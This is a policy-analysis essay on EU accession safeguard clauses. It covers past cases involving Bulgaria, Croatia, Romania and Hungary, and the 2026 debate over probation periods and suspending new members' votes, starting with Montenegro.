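The order of events suggests that the measure made a difference. Bulgaria had known about the problems since 2005, and neither EASA's criticism nor the Commission's warning had been enough to get them fixed. Bulgaria fixed most of them within 11 months of the measure taking effect. But this was a favourable case for a safeguard clause. EASA could count the failures and check each correction, and Bulgaria could make most of the corrections by hiring and training a few people. The airlines also had a strong commercial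 reason to press their government to make them.

### Croatia's arrest-warrant law

On 28 June 2013, three days before Croatia joined the EU, its parliament changed the national law on the European Arrest Warrant so that Croatia would not hand over anyone to another member state for a crime committed before 7 August 2002. Croatians called the amended law *Lex Perković*, after the former Yugoslav intelligence officer Josip Perković. German prosecutors had issued a warrant for him in 2005 over the 1983 murder of a Yugoslav dissident in Bavaria, according to DW's *Croatia bows to EU pressure*.

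Croatia passed a law in 2010 that fully complied with the EU's rules, and the other members ratified its accession treaty on that basis. Subotić notes that the Commission's final monitoring report, in March 2013, concluded that Croatia had completed the ten outstanding priority actions. By late June, monitoring had ended and no government could still threaten to withhold ratification. Croatia's parliament then changed the law despite the Commission's warnings.

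Austria, France and Italy did have a similar cut-off date, which the EU law of 2002 had let governments declare when they adopted it. Croatia could have asked for the same exception in its accession negotiations but had not. By 6 September 2013, Croatia had received 121 requests under the warrant, 23 of them for crimes committed before the cut-off, according to the Commission's statement in EU Reporter's *Commission takes action to ensure Croatia correctly implements the European Arrest Warrant*.

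The Commission objected repeatedly over the summer. Croatia offered to restore the earlier law, but only from 15 July 2014. The Commission called this delay unjustified, since Croatia had needed only a few days to change the law. On 18 September it started the procedure under Article 39, the justice and home affairs clause, and gave the other governments ten working days to comment. It wanted to monitor Croatia more closely and suspend its funding to prepare for Schengen.

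Accounts differ on whether Croatia was penalised. Subotić writes that the Commission imposed the monitoring and froze €120 million intended for 2013 and 2014. But the Commission's statement described these measures as a "proposed action". *EC initiates consultations on sanctions against Croatia* (tportal, 2013) reports that a Commission spokeswoman said the same day that the Commission would make a final decision only after consulting the other governments. Croatia had already received €40 million of the money, so only the €80 million for 2014 was at risk.

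Croatia and the Commission reached a deal on 25 September, before the governments' deadline for comments. Croatia agreed to remove the cut-off without conditions, with the change taking effect by 1 January 2014. According to Hina's *Croatia, European Commission reach agreement on extradition law*, justice commissioner Viviane Reding said she would decide whether to end the procedure once Croatia had changed its law. The penalties therefore seem to have remained a proposal. Croatia handed Perković over to Germany in January 2014.

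After a summer of letters, Croatia had offered only to change the law a year later, but within a week of being threatened with penalties it made a much better offer. The money at stake probably explains only part of this. Croatia had been a member for 11 weeks, and the dispute embarrassed a government that wanted to show it belonged. Like Bulgaria's aviation problems, the breach was easy to prove, and it was even easier to undo, because parliament only had to delete one provision.

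The Commission also could not bring ordinary infringement proceedings, because a transitional rule in the Lisbon Treaty barred them until December 2014 for older EU laws on criminal justice, including the arrest warrant. Without the safeguard clause, it could have done little except keep writing letters.

### Monitoring courts and corruption

The European Commission set up the CVM on 13 December 2006, in one decision for Bulgaria and another for Romania. It based both decisions on the internal-market and justice clauses. In both areas, members have to rely on one another's courts and officials. The Commission reasoned in *2006/929/EC* (2006), the decision on Bulgaria, that they can do so only if every member has an independent and effective judiciary.

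Romania had four benchmarks and Bulgaria six. Bulgaria had to do the following:

- amend its constitution to remove any doubt about the independence and accountability of the judiciary
- pass and carry out a new law on the judicial system and a new civil procedure code
- continue to reform the judiciary, and publish an evaluation every year
- investigate allegations of high-level corruption without political bias
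- take further measures against corruption, especially at the borders and in local government
- carry out a strategy against organised crime, including confiscating criminals' assets.

Some of these were clear tasks, such as passing a new code, but others had no obvious end. EASA could report that Bulgaria had dealt with 44 of 45 findings, but there was no set number of "further measures" against corruption to complete. The Commission had to judge how many were enough, and it could also propose new requirements along the way.

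The Commission's main threat was to suspend other members' duty to carry out Bulgarian or Romanian court decisions, including arrest warrants. This was a poor fit for the problem, because suspension would have helped people fleeing Bulgarian courts, some of them presumably wanted for corruption, and done little harm to a minister obstructing reform. The threat also expired at the end of 2009, while the CVM, which had no end date, continued for nearly 14 more years.

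In January 2017 the Commission gave Romania 12 recommendations and said that carrying them out would be enough to end the CVM, as long as nothing clearly reversed Romania's progress. Romania then reversed some of that progress by amending its laws on judges and prosecutors between 2017 and 2019, partly by emergency decree. In November 2018 the Commission added eight more recommendations. By June 2021 it was praising Romania's renewed efforts, and in November 2022 it concluded that Romania had met all four benchmarks, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) .../… of 15.9.2023 repealing Decision 2006/928/EC* (2023).

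The Commission had reached the same conclusion about Bulgaria in 2019 and stopped reporting on it, but it did not formally end either country's monitoring until 15 September 2023, after both had completed some final commitments that June.

One of Romania's final commitments under the CVM was to align its two criminal codes with rulings of its constitutional court, and its parliament passed the necessary law on 28 June 2023. The same reform was part of the plan under which Romania was receiving money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. It is hard to know whether the CVM or the money mattered more to the parliament, but the EU had requested reforms through the CVM for 16 years, and the CVM had no funds to pay for them.

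By 2023 the Commission could also monitor the two countries through its annual report on the rule of law in every member state, which has included recommendations since 2022. The report covers some subjects that the CVM did not, such as press freedom, and treats Bulgaria and Romania like every other member.

### The Court makes the benchmarks binding

For years it was unclear whether the CVM had any legal force. Associations of Romanian judges and prosecutors challenged the changes of 2017 to 2019 in Romanian courts, relying on the Commission's critical reports. Under some Romanian case law, however, EU law did not take precedence over the constitution, and judges could not use the CVM decision to review whether a law was constitutional. The courts hearing these challenges asked the Court of Justice what the decision and the reports required.

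On 18 May 2021, in Case C-83/19 and others, the Court replied that the decision and its benchmarks had bound Romania since it joined the EU, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice rules on a series of Romanian reforms* (2021). Romania had to work towards the benchmarks and avoid any measure that could put them at risk. The recommendations in the Commission's reports had less force, but Romania had to take "due account" of them.

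One of the changes the Court then considered had allowed the government to make temporary appointments to the top posts in the Judicial Inspectorate, which investigates misconduct by judges, without following the ordinary procedure. The Court said this was likely to raise doubts about whether the government could use the inspectorate to put pressure on judges. Another change had given a special section of prosecutors the sole power to investigate crimes by judges and prosecutors. The Court allowed such a section only if there was an objective reason for it and it could not become a tool of political control. It left Romanian courts to check whether the section met these conditions.

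Finally, the Court held that Romanian judges had to set aside any national law, including constitutional law, that conflicted with the CVM decision. Judges could therefore enforce the CVM's benchmarks without the Commission, which could no longer adopt new safeguard measures.

The ruling came more than 14 years after the CVM began, so it can explain only the last part of Romania's record. In 2022 Romania adopted new justice laws, which among other things changed how the Judicial Inspectorate was run. This kind of enforcement also relies on judges independent enough to rule against their government, so a government that gains control of its courts can escape it.

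### Schengen as leverage

Other members could exert more pressure than the Commission, because Bulgaria and Romania could enter Schengen only with their unanimous agreement. In December 2010 France and Germany wrote in a joint letter that the two countries should not join until there had been positive developments, as Subotić recounts. In *Commission closes the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM) for Bulgaria and Romania*, the European Commission insisted that it had never linked the CVM to Schengen and that both countries had met all the conditions for Schengen for 12 years. The Netherlands nevertheless gave the CVM as one of its reasons for vetoing Bulgaria's entry, according to BNT's *European Commission formally closes the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism for Bulgaria* (2023).

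There were good reasons to link Schengen entry to progress against corruption. A country that cannot control corruption at its borders is a risk to every other country in an area without border checks. Bulgarian and Romanian voters also wanted to join Schengen, so a governing party could hope to gain votes by securing entry. Subotić cites research from 2012 that found the link had significantly strengthened the incentives to reform.

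Events after 2012 make the policy look less successful. Romania weakened its judicial reforms between 2017 and 2019, while it was still waiting to join Schengen. In November 2022 the Commission announced that Romania had met every CVM benchmark, but Austria vetoed its entry the next month, citing irregular migration. Romanian politicians who had supported unpopular reforms for the sake of Schengen still had not secured entry.

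Checks on people travelling between the Schengen area and Bulgaria or Romania ended on 31 March 2024 for air and sea travel and on 1 January 2025 at land borders, exactly 18 years after the two countries joined the EU. Hauliers and ordinary travellers bore much of the burden of the delay, although they had no control over the courts.

### What researchers found

The effect of the CVM is hard to measure because nobody knows what Bulgaria and Romania would have done without it. They also had more severe problems than the countries that joined in 2004, so a simple comparison between the two groups would be biased against the CVM.

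In *The EU's Cooperation and Verification Mechanism* (2012), a policy analysis for the Swedish research institute SIEPS, Milada Anna Vachudova and Aneta Spendzharova concluded that the CVM had not solved the problems with corruption and the courts in Bulgaria and Romania, but had given politicians stronger reasons to pursue reform. It worked best when the EU combined it with sanctions or rewards, or when reform also helped a party win elections. They suggested that so much remained to be done after entry because the EU had checked in some areas only whether the two countries had adopted its rules, and had few specific rules on corruption to enforce.

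In *Does monitoring without enforcement make a difference?*, Corina Lacatus and Ulrich Sedelmeier took a more systematic approach. They classified the Commission's assessments in the CVM reports of how each country was controlling corruption, so that they could compare them. They found that monitoring could improve compliance even without penalties, though most commentators had dismissed such monitoring.

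Their data came from the Commission, which had reasons to present the CVM as a success or to keep pressure on a government. If it softened its language for political reasons, the coding would record this as progress. The method is more convincing for comparing the two countries, since the Commission assessed both at the same time. In an earlier paper, *Compliance with the European Union's Anti-Corruption Conditions*, Sedelmeier and Lacatus asked why Romania had done better than Bulgaria under the same mechanism.

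A likely reason is that Romania had a specialised anti-corruption prosecution service, which later prosecuted many senior politicians. The Commission's reports gave these prosecutors public support, and a government that tried to weaken them could expect criticism from Brussels. Bulgaria had no equally effective institution. If this is right, monitoring can strengthen people already trying to enforce the rules, but it does much less where there are few of them.

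In *Monitoring, Money and Migrants*, Levitz and Pop-Eleches used international governance indicators and a survey of Bulgarians to test whether Bulgaria and Romania had abandoned their reforms after joining. They found that reform had slowed, but they found no systematic evidence of backsliding. The two countries were on much the same path as the central and eastern European countries that had joined in 2004 without a CVM. This could mean that the CVM made up for a worse starting point, or that it made little difference. The governance indicators are too broad to show whether, for example, a court became more willing to convict a minister.

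Sedelmeier compared infringement cases from the first four years after the 2004 enlargement and found that the new members from central and eastern Europe, which had no CVM, had complied with EU law better than almost all the old members. Many people had expected the new members to stop trying once they had joined.

Infringement cases are an incomplete measure, however. The Commission can fairly easily tell when a government has missed the deadline for passing a law, but it is much harder to tell when officials aren't applying it. The cases are also a poor guide to the state of a country's democracy, because a government can pass every EU law on product safety on time while filling its highest court with loyalists.

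The EU demanded more of Croatia before entry instead of repeating the CVM. Croatia had to meet 104 benchmarks to close 31 of its negotiating chapters, according to Vlašić Feketija and Łazowski in *The Seventh EU Enlargement*. It also had to show a "track record" of applying its new laws for some time. Vlašić Feketija and Łazowski point out that a track record takes time to build, but the EU left the chapter on courts and fundamental rights until late and gave Croatia only a year, from June 2010 to June 2011, to open and close it. Towards the end, supporters of Croatian membership used Croatia's results to argue that no monitoring would be necessary after entry.

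Croatia's change to its arrest-warrant law suggests that this was too optimistic. But a CVM focused on judicial reform might not have prevented the change, since the Commission was already watching closely and had warned Croatia's parliament before it voted.

### Why did the Commission use the clauses so rarely?

In September 2013 a Commission source told the Croatian news site tportal that the EU had never activated a safeguard clause (*Croatia would be first country for safeguard clauses to be activated*, 2013). The clauses were so obscure by then that the source had overlooked the one activated over Bulgaria's airlines.

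The clauses may have deterred new members so well that the Commission rarely needed to use them, or the Commission may have known about serious failures and been reluctant to act. If deterrence was the main reason, new members should have behaved well while the clauses were in force and worse after they expired. If the Commission was reluctant, there should be cases in which it found a serious problem and did not use the clauses.

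Croatia's quick retreat shows that a threat could work once the Commission had made it credible. The 2004 entrants' good compliance record is also consistent with deterrence. But Sedelmeier and Tanja Börzel later found that the eastern enlargement had still not worsened compliance with EU law long after the clauses had expired. The new members probably complied for other reasons, such as the expertise their ministries had built up before entry and the ordinary threat of infringement proceedings.

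Other cases also suggest that the Commission was reluctant to use safeguards. It criticised both Bulgaria and Romania in its CVM reports between 2007 and 2009, when it could still have suspended recognition of their court decisions, but it never did. Even in aviation, where lives were at risk, it waited more than a year after EASA's first criticism before acting.

According to Hina's *Government amends extradition law*, Croatia's prime minister, Zoran Milanović, complained that Czechia had also limited its use of the arrest warrant, and that the Commission "tolerated that for years". He had an obvious interest in saying so. The Commission could have answered that it had lost its safeguard powers over Czechia in 2007 and could not yet bring infringement proceedings, but that would not explain why it did nothing before then, during Czechia's first three years as a member.

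The Commission was willing to penalise Bulgaria in other ways. In July 2008 it suspended about €500 million of EU funds because of corruption and poor management. It lifted the suspension a year later, but by then the deadline for using the money had passed. According to the Commission's first CVM report on Bulgaria (European Commission, 2007), the country had also joined under special measures on food safety and farm funds.

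This suggests that the Commission's reluctance depended on the penalty. It was willing to withhold money or restrict aircraft because these measures targeted the people or institutions responsible. Refusing to carry out Bulgarian arrest warrants would have damaged police cooperation and might have let criminals go free. The clauses left the Commission free to choose a better penalty.

### Hungary after the three years were over

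In 2026 five of the six founding members of the EU called for stronger safeguards in future accession treaties, citing the difficulties with Hungary, according to CeSPI's *The European Commission is preparing new proposals to reform the enlargement process* (2026). Hungary joined on 1 May 2004, and the Commission could invoke the safeguard clauses against it for only three years, until May 2007. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution without any other party's support.

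Two other countries also ran into trouble long after the safeguard clauses had expired.

| Country | Joined | Last date to invoke the clauses | Government began to weaken the courts | Approximate time since entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | May 2004 | End of April 2007 | After the 2010 election | 6 years |
| Poland | May 2004 | End of April 2007 | After the 2015 election | 11 years |
| Romania | January 2007 | End of December 2009 | 2017 | 10 years |

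A ten-year limit would have covered the first four years of Orbán's government, but not the changes in Poland or most of those in Romania.

More time would not have been enough by itself. The Hungarian government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which let it replace many senior judges at once. The justice clause of 2003 was meant for other problems. It covered only mutual recognition, so the Commission would have had to argue that courts in other member states would lose trust in Hungarian judgments.

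The Commission instead brought infringement proceedings, and in November 2012 the Court ruled that the change was unlawful age discrimination. By then the government had filled many of the posts. When the Commission objected to parts of a new Hungarian media law in 2011, Hungary corrected them and avoided sanctions. In both cases the Commission won on a specific legal question, but the government kept much of the political control it wanted.

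Romania may offer the best evidence for monitoring that does not expire. When its government began to weaken the courts, the Commission was still reporting on them against benchmarks that had already been agreed. It reported that reforms were being undone, added recommendations and refused to close the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM). Romanian judges used the benchmarks to challenge the new laws. Romania then reversed many of the changes, whereas Hungary did not reverse its own in the years after 2010.

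The two countries also differed in other ways, however. Romania's government did not have a two-thirds majority, faced mass protests in 2017 and lost a confidence vote in 2019. In Hungary, Orbán stayed in power long enough to appoint most of the people who might have stopped him. The CVM gave the Romanian government's opponents better arguments and eventually a legal basis for challenging it, but they could still win elections and court cases at home.

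## Can a country be admitted without a full vote?

Every country that joined the EU in 2004, 2007 or 2013 had a full vote in the Council from its first day as a member. In 2004 Polish farmers got a quarter of the normal EU subsidy and Polish welders needed permits to work in Germany, but Poland's government could block an EU tax law, just as France's could. Montenegro's draft accession treaty may end this practice. In November 2026 EU ambassadors broadly supported a ten-year probation period during which the EU could suspend the country's vote.

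The debate mixes up withholding a new member's veto from the day it joins and suspending its vote after a breach. Suppose Montenegro joins in 2028 and two years later opposes new EU sanctions, which require unanimity. If its accession treaty withheld the veto from the start, the other members could adopt the sanctions however well Montenegro had behaved. If the treaty only let the EU suspend Montenegro's vote after a breach, Montenegro could block the sanctions unless the EU had already done so.

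| | Veto withheld from entry | Vote suspended after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses out | Every newcomer | Only a newcomer that breaks stated rules |
| What it loses | The power to block decisions that need unanimity | Its vote in the Council |
| When it recovers its rights | On a fixed date, or once the EU has reformed its voting rules | When it has repaired the breach |

Votes in the Council are already not completely equal, because countries outside the euro have no vote on some decisions about the euro area. But this rule applies to older members such as Sweden as well as newer ones such as Poland, and it covers decisions about a currency they do not use. The new proposals would let other governments decide matters that also bind the new member.

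### Why the veto matters more than the vote

A small country's vote rarely matters when the Council decides by qualified majority, which requires 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Montenegro would add one state and a little over 0.1% of the population. But foreign policy, tax, enlargement and the EU's long-term budget require unanimity, so Montenegro, with 600,000 people, would have the same power to block a decision as Germany, with 83 million.

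One more veto still makes little difference on average. Suppose each government blocks one decision in a hundred, independently of the others. All 27 governments would agree on 76% of decisions, and 28 would agree on 75%. If nine countries joined instead of one, the figure would be 70%. Real governments bargain and copy one another, so these numbers are only an illustration, but the case for limiting vetoes seems weak for Montenegro alone and stronger for all the candidates together.

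Governments worry more about a single member repeatedly blocking decisions, which even a small country can do. According to European Western Balkans (2026), citing Politico, France, Germany and the Netherlands fear that a new member could change its government and then obstruct EU policy, as Hungary did under its former prime minister Viktor Orbán.

### Is it legal to withhold the veto?

Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union allows only the "adjustments" that an admission entails, and no accession treaty has used it to withhold voting rights from a new member. Under Tezcan's narrow reading of "adjustments", limiting a new member's veto would go too far. A limit might pass the Commission's broader 1978 test, since the extra vetoes result from enlargement, but only if it didn't alter the treaties' fundamental principles. Whether it would alter them depends mainly on the principle of equality.

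Article 4(2) requires the EU to respect the equality of its member states before the treaties. The fullest defence of a temporary limit is Blockmans (2023), *The legality of a temporal suspension of veto rights for new EU Member States*. He accepts that a limit would treat new and old members differently, but argues that equality is a constitutional principle, not an absolute right, so the EU may depart from it for a legitimate aim if the measure is suitable and necessary. The aim here is to keep the institutions working efficiently and democratically. A temporary limit would give the newcomer's representatives time to learn how the institutions work, and the EU time to negotiate its own reforms.

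The limit is clearly suitable, because a country without a veto cannot misuse one. It is harder to show that the limit is necessary, because the members could instead abolish the veto for everyone in the fields concerned, which would treat all members equally. Supporters of the limit can reply that abolition also requires unanimity, so it may never happen. That is probably true, but newcomers would then be giving up a right because the old members refuse to give up theirs.

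Subotić adds that the EU has tolerated temporary differences before, including the limits on workers and the special conditions for Croatia's shipyards. These precedents are only partly relevant, because a government can use its veto to protect its other rights. Poland had to accept the phase-in of farm payments to join. But in December 2005, 19 months after it joined, EU leaders needed its consent to agree on the 2007 to 2013 budget. Without a veto, Poland would have been in a much weaker position.

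Any limit on a new member's vote would probably need a firm end date, because one that lasted "until the EU has reformed" might never end. In its ruling on British potato imports, the Court of Justice said that old members could accept a new member's privilege only temporarily, and the same reasoning should protect new members.

### Is it legal to suspend a vote outside Article 7?

A clause that suspends a country's vote after a breach raises fewer problems of equality, since the country can avoid suspension by keeping the rules. But under Article 7, a member can currently lose its vote only if all the other governments agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. Members accepted the risk of losing their votes on these strict terms, so critics can argue that an accession treaty should not offer an easier route.

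This strictness has made Article 7 almost unusable. In June 2025, Hungary threatened to block the renewal of EU sanctions. Some governments wanted to suspend Hungary's vote but lacked the support, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). By then, scholars were suggesting ways around the problem. One was to exclude Hungary from the Council on the grounds that its government was not democratically accountable. Another was for all the other members to leave the EU and found a new one without Hungary.

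Supporters of an accession clause have a good legal answer. An Act of Accession has the same rank as the founding treaties, so it can add a special rule for new members, and Article 7 contains no wording that makes it the only way to suspend a vote. Because the Court does not review the terms of an Act, the clause would be very hard to overturn once every member had ratified it.

The Court could still review a decision to suspend a new member's vote under an accession clause. Unless the accession treaty said otherwise, it could examine whether the suspension was justified and proportionate, as well as whether the EU followed the procedure. When the EU suspends a vote under Article 7, the Court may check only the procedure, so a new member might be better protected on this point than an old one.

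The legal objections therefore matter most before the governments sign. They give a reluctant government or parliament reasons to refuse, but they would probably not help a country that accepted the terms and later regretted them.

### The staged accession model

The idea of limiting the veto comes largely from the staged accession model, which researchers at two think tanks, CEP in Belgrade and CEPS in Brussels, published in 2021. They argued that candidates have too little reason to keep reforming because they get most of the benefits of membership only when they join. Under their model, candidates would gain benefits gradually and become members in the third stage, but without a veto for a time.

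The model is meant to help candidates as well as reassure members. *As POLITICO Reports*, by the think tank CEP, describes the danger that a country meets every condition and still cannot join because the EU has not reformed itself. A temporary limit on its voting rights would let it in. The limit would also prevent a newcomer from blocking neighbours that are still negotiating. Slovenia, a member since 2004, held up Croatia's accession talks from December 2008 until September 2009 because of a border dispute.

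The 2023 version of the model added longer and stronger safeguard clauses. It now contained both a limit on every newcomer and penalties for those that broke the rules.

The Commission moved towards the penalties. Before Marta Kos became enlargement commissioner in 2024, she told the European Parliament that she would work on safeguards to stop countries from reversing their progress after accession. According to Subotić, the Commission wrote in November 2025 that future treaties would need stronger protection against backsliding.

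### Membership first?

Early in 2026 the Commission also considered an idea called "membership first", mainly with Ukraine in mind. A country normally completes its reforms before joining. Under this approach it would join sooner, for geopolitical reasons, and gain many membership rights later. The Jacques Delors Institute describes this as political accession before effective integration.

Limits on voting would matter much more if a country joined before meeting the conditions. Montenegro is supposed to have met them by the time it enters, so its safeguards are there in case it later stops meeting them. A country admitted early would fall short from its first day as a member, and the EU could no longer press it to comply by threatening to refuse entry.

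In a speech in Tallinn that February, Kos welcomed a discussion of different models for Ukraine but insisted that full membership would come only after full reforms, according to European Western Balkans' *Montenegro’s EU accession treaty should be the first of a new generation* (2026). Her wording does not clearly rule out a lesser form of membership in the meantime.

### The five governments' proposal

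In their non-paper of June 2026, Germany, France and the Benelux countries asked for an "in-depth discussion" of temporary limits on new members' votes in fields that require unanimity, such as foreign and security policy, the EU's long-term budget and parts of enlargement policy. They said the EU should consider the "legal and political sensitivities", and they did not propose how long the limits should last.

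The five were more definite about breaches. They wanted a binding ban on "regression" from EU values and a new safeguard clause lasting longer than the three years in earlier treaties, according to European Western Balkans' *EU members propose improved accession treaties to uphold support for enlargement* (2026). The EU could invoke the clause for serious shortcomings or backsliding on the rule of law, democratic principles or media freedom, none of which the older clauses mention directly.

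The five also wanted some response to follow automatically, because the Commission had seldom used the older clauses even when it found serious problems. But the five did not make clear whether this response would be a penalty or only an investigation into whether to impose one. An automatic investigation would do much less to overcome the Commission's reluctance.

Agence Europe's *Benelux, France and Germany propose limiting voting rights of new countries* also mentions a request for safeguards against breaches of the principle of sincere cooperation, which requires members to help one another carry out the EU's tasks. A clause on the rule of law would not cover a government that has independent courts and a free press but uses its veto to extract favours.

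The five argued that better treaties would help win ratification in every member state. Subotić cites a survey from late 2025 in which 52% of EU citizens supported further enlargement, but majorities opposed it in Germany, France, Austria, Czechia and Belgium, three of which signed the non-paper. In France, an accession treaty needs either a referendum or a three-fifths majority in parliament.

### The Commission's draft clauses

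Commission president Ursula von der Leyen confirmed on 1 October 2026 that new accession treaties would contain safeguards, as earlier ones had, according to Portal Analitika's *Fon der Lajen o zaštitnim mehanizmima* (2026). Five days later the Commission proposed letting candidates take part in EU policies and programmes earlier, and giving the EU stronger protection if they broke their commitments after joining. Tuhina's *Nova pravila proširenje* reports Kos's assurance that the EU would use the safeguards only for serious breaches of the rule of law, democracy and European values.

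The Commission then circulated draft legal texts in a non-paper, covered in The New Union Post's *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work* (2026). According to The New Union Post's *EU members discuss safeguard clauses for new accessions* (2026), ambassadors had to say quickly whether the proposals were a "credible basis" for the work, because Montenegro's negotiations were nearly finished.

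The plan under discussion in late October included a 15-year probation period and the possible suspension of voting rights, and governments disagreed about both (Euronews, *EU begins talks on tougher safeguards for newcomers*, 2026). Ireland, which held the Council's rotating presidency, suggested a ten-year period that could be extended by five. But on 16 November governments were still split over suspending voting rights, how to trigger measures and monitoring before entry (Euronews, *EU countries weigh shorter probation period for newcomers*, 2026).

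Three days later, Euronews' *EU moves towards 10-year probation period for new members* (2026) reported that the ambassadors broadly supported a ten-year probation period. In the version they discussed, a new member could lose its vote for blocking EU decisions as well as for breaches, according to Euronews' *ЕС собирается ввести 10‑летний испытательный срок для новых членов, начиная с Черногории* (2026).

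| Term | Position in November 2026 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious breaches of the rule of law, democracy or EU values; also blocking EU decisions | When a veto counts as blocking |
| Decider | Governments split on the procedure | Whether the Commission can act alone, and what majority the Council would need |
| Measures | Possible suspension of voting rights | Which votes, and which milder penalties would come first |
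| Duration | Ten years, with broad support | Whether the EU could add five years, and on what grounds |
| Monitoring | To continue after entry, if the Commission gets its way | Whether governments will agree |

It would be strange to suspend a country's vote for blocking decisions, because voting against a sanction or a budget breaks no rule and unanimity is meant to let each government do so. A country that can lose its vote by using its veto has almost no veto. The clause would then bring back much of what the staged accession model proposed, but with less certainty for the newcomer, which could not know in advance which objections the others would tolerate.

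A narrower rule might work. The treaty could cover only a government that blocks a decision in order to obtain something unrelated, such as the release of frozen EU funds. Even then, the motive would be hard to prove, because a government can nearly always find a relevant reason for its vote.

### Who should decide?

Who decides on suspension may matter more than how long the probation lasts. If the decision had to be unanimous, one friendly government could prevent it, as under Article 7. No government could block it if the Commission could act alone, as it can under the older internal-market and justice clauses. But the Commission has been reluctant to use even mild measures against a member, and suspending a government's vote would be a much bigger step than grounding an airline.

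Stratulat (2026) suggests a compromise in *Safeguards and post-accession conditionality for Montenegro*: the Commission would propose a measure, which would take effect unless the Council blocked it by qualified majority before a deadline. A new member's allies would have to assemble a large coalition to protect that country from the measure.

This would make the clause easy to use, perhaps too easy for a penalty as serious as losing the right to vote. After Montenegro joins, at least 15 of the 27 other governments, representing 65% of the population, would have to object to block a measure. The five governments behind the June non-paper represent about 40%, so they could keep any measure in force by themselves once the Commission had proposed it.

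That may be an acceptable drawback for restrictions on funds or market access if it makes the clause work. For restrictions on voting, requiring an ordinary qualified majority in favour would be easier to justify. One or two allies still could not block the decision, and the newcomer would know that most governments had judged it to be in breach.

Stratulat's list of standard measures includes suspending mutual recognition in specific areas, stricter controls on public contracts and state aid, and conditions on access to some EU funds, but not suspending votes. She allows temporary arrangements against the misuse of unanimity only in exceptional cases, in areas that the safeguard directly affects. For example, a new member that broke its commitments on the courts might lose its veto on judicial cooperation but keep it on tax.

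### Monitoring after entry

The draft treaty for Montenegro also contains a new tool to monitor for backsliding. The Commission wants to keep using it after the country joins, but some governments question what it would add, according to Euronews' *Commission wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joins the EU* (2026).

They have a point, because the Commission already reports every year on the rule of law in all member states. But using a suspension clause requires evidence, and these general reports do not assess whether a country has kept the specific promises in its accession treaty. Romania's experience suggests that agreed benchmarks can also help judges and others who oppose backsliding at home. The question is whether Montenegro's monitoring would have such benchmarks, and whether anyone could end it once the country had met them. Stratulat would link monitoring to the existing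 annual review instead of creating another open-ended mechanism like the CVM.

### Would a country that keeps the rules notice?

Opponents mainly object that the clauses would create two classes of member. Jovana Marović, in BiEPAG's *Fair Safeguards for Montenegro’s EU Accession Treaty* (2026), accepts that existing members need credible assurance that reforms will last, but argues that Montenegro should not face prolonged second-tier membership. Statement's opinion article *EU’s Hypocrisy Over Rule of Law and New Member States* calls the five governments' plans a threat to the European project.

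Kos answered this objection in Tallinn. She said the treaties did not allow two-tier membership for countries fully aligned with EU law, and that new members that respect the rules "will not even notice those safeguards". But she said the safeguards had to "bite hard" if a country went backwards on the rule of law.

Her answer works for a clause that covers only serious, well-defined breaches, since a country with independent courts would lose nothing in practice. It does not work if new members start without a veto, because each would notice the lack at the first unanimous decision it disliked. It works only partly if blocking a decision can also trigger the clause. A government that kept every rule would still have to consider before each veto whether it might lose its vote.

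Even a narrow clause could affect how other members treat a newcomer. In a tense negotiation, an older member might hint that it would support an investigation unless Montenegro gave way. Whether such a threat was believable would depend on who made the decision and how precise the trigger was.

### Vague values and precise breaches

"European values" are much harder to measure than staff shortages at an aviation authority. The older clauses worked best when the breach was easy to prove. With a vague trigger, the Commission might again hesitate to act because it could not prove its case, and the country could again dismiss any decision as political.

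Subotić would have the treaty name the types of conduct that can lead to penalties, including persistent failure to enforce EU law, systemic attacks on judicial independence and misuse of EU funds. Stratulat would add sustained failure to meet the final benchmarks from the accession negotiations. Both would also have the treaty list the possible penalties in advance.

A precise list also has a drawback, because governments can work around it. Stratulat points out that in Hungary and Poland the damage came partly through gradual changes to appointments and political pressure on oversight bodies, without formal breaches of the treaties. She therefore wants the safeguards to protect the way a country appoints judges, prosecutors and regulators, and to apply to interference before the whole system fails. This seems better than a general reference to values, because inspectors can compare a country's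 appointment rules with those in force on the day it joined.

### Candidates without a say, and old members without a test

Montenegro has negotiated many of its other terms, but the EU told it that the safeguards were not negotiable, according to Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026). Candidates have never been able to negotiate the content of EU law, but the safeguards are new rules written only for new members. Montenegro must still sign and ratify the treaty, so it could refuse the safeguards, but only by giving up membership.

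Imposing the terms saves time and prevents each candidate from bargaining them down. But a future Montenegrin government that wanted to control the courts could easily tell voters that Brussels had made the country a second-class member without asking. Subotić, who supports long safeguards, warns that people in the new member states will stay pro-European after joining only if they accept the terms. CEP's *A Quid Pro Quo Approach to Enlargement Reform* notes that some candidates already have reservations.

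The exemption for old members is harder to defend. Nobody could have used the clauses against Orbán in 2026, although the press calls them "anti-Orbán", because Hungary joined under a different treaty. If an old member and Montenegro weakened their courts in the same way in 2030, only Montenegro would face the new clause, and the old member might help decide Montenegro's punishment. Old members also use vetoes for their own reasons, as Austria did when it kept Romania out of Schengen after the Commission had found Romania ready.

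Subotić answers that the probation period gives the EU time to agree on stronger rules for everyone. The newcomer would then move from the special clauses to those general rules. This would be fair if the reform happened. The European Commission (2026) has long wanted to reconsider unanimity in key policy areas and expects it to become even harder to reach in a larger EU. But the clauses may make reform less likely, because old members who are protected against a difficult newcomer have less reason to give up their own vetoes.

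According to CeSPI, proposals to suspend a new member's votes or funds face strong opposition.

### Testing ten years on past cases

Subotić supports a period of up to ten years because ten years covers more than two full terms of government. The table applies periods of ten and 15 years to backsliding and some well-known vetoes by countries that joined in 2004 or later.

| Event | Time since entry | Within 10 years? | Within 15 years? |
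|---|---|---|---|
| Poland blocks talks on an EU–Russia agreement, November 2006 | 2½ years | Yes | Yes |
| Slovenia blocks Croatia's accession talks, December 2008 | 4½ years | Yes | Yes |
| Hungary's government weakens the courts, from 2010 | From 6 years | Until April 2014 | Until April 2019 |
| Poland's government weakens the courts, from late 2015 | From 11½ years | No | Until April 2019 |
| Romania's government weakens the courts, 2017 to 2019 | 10 to 12 years | No | Yes |
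| Bulgaria blocks North Macedonia's accession talks, November 2020 | Almost 14 years | No | Yes |
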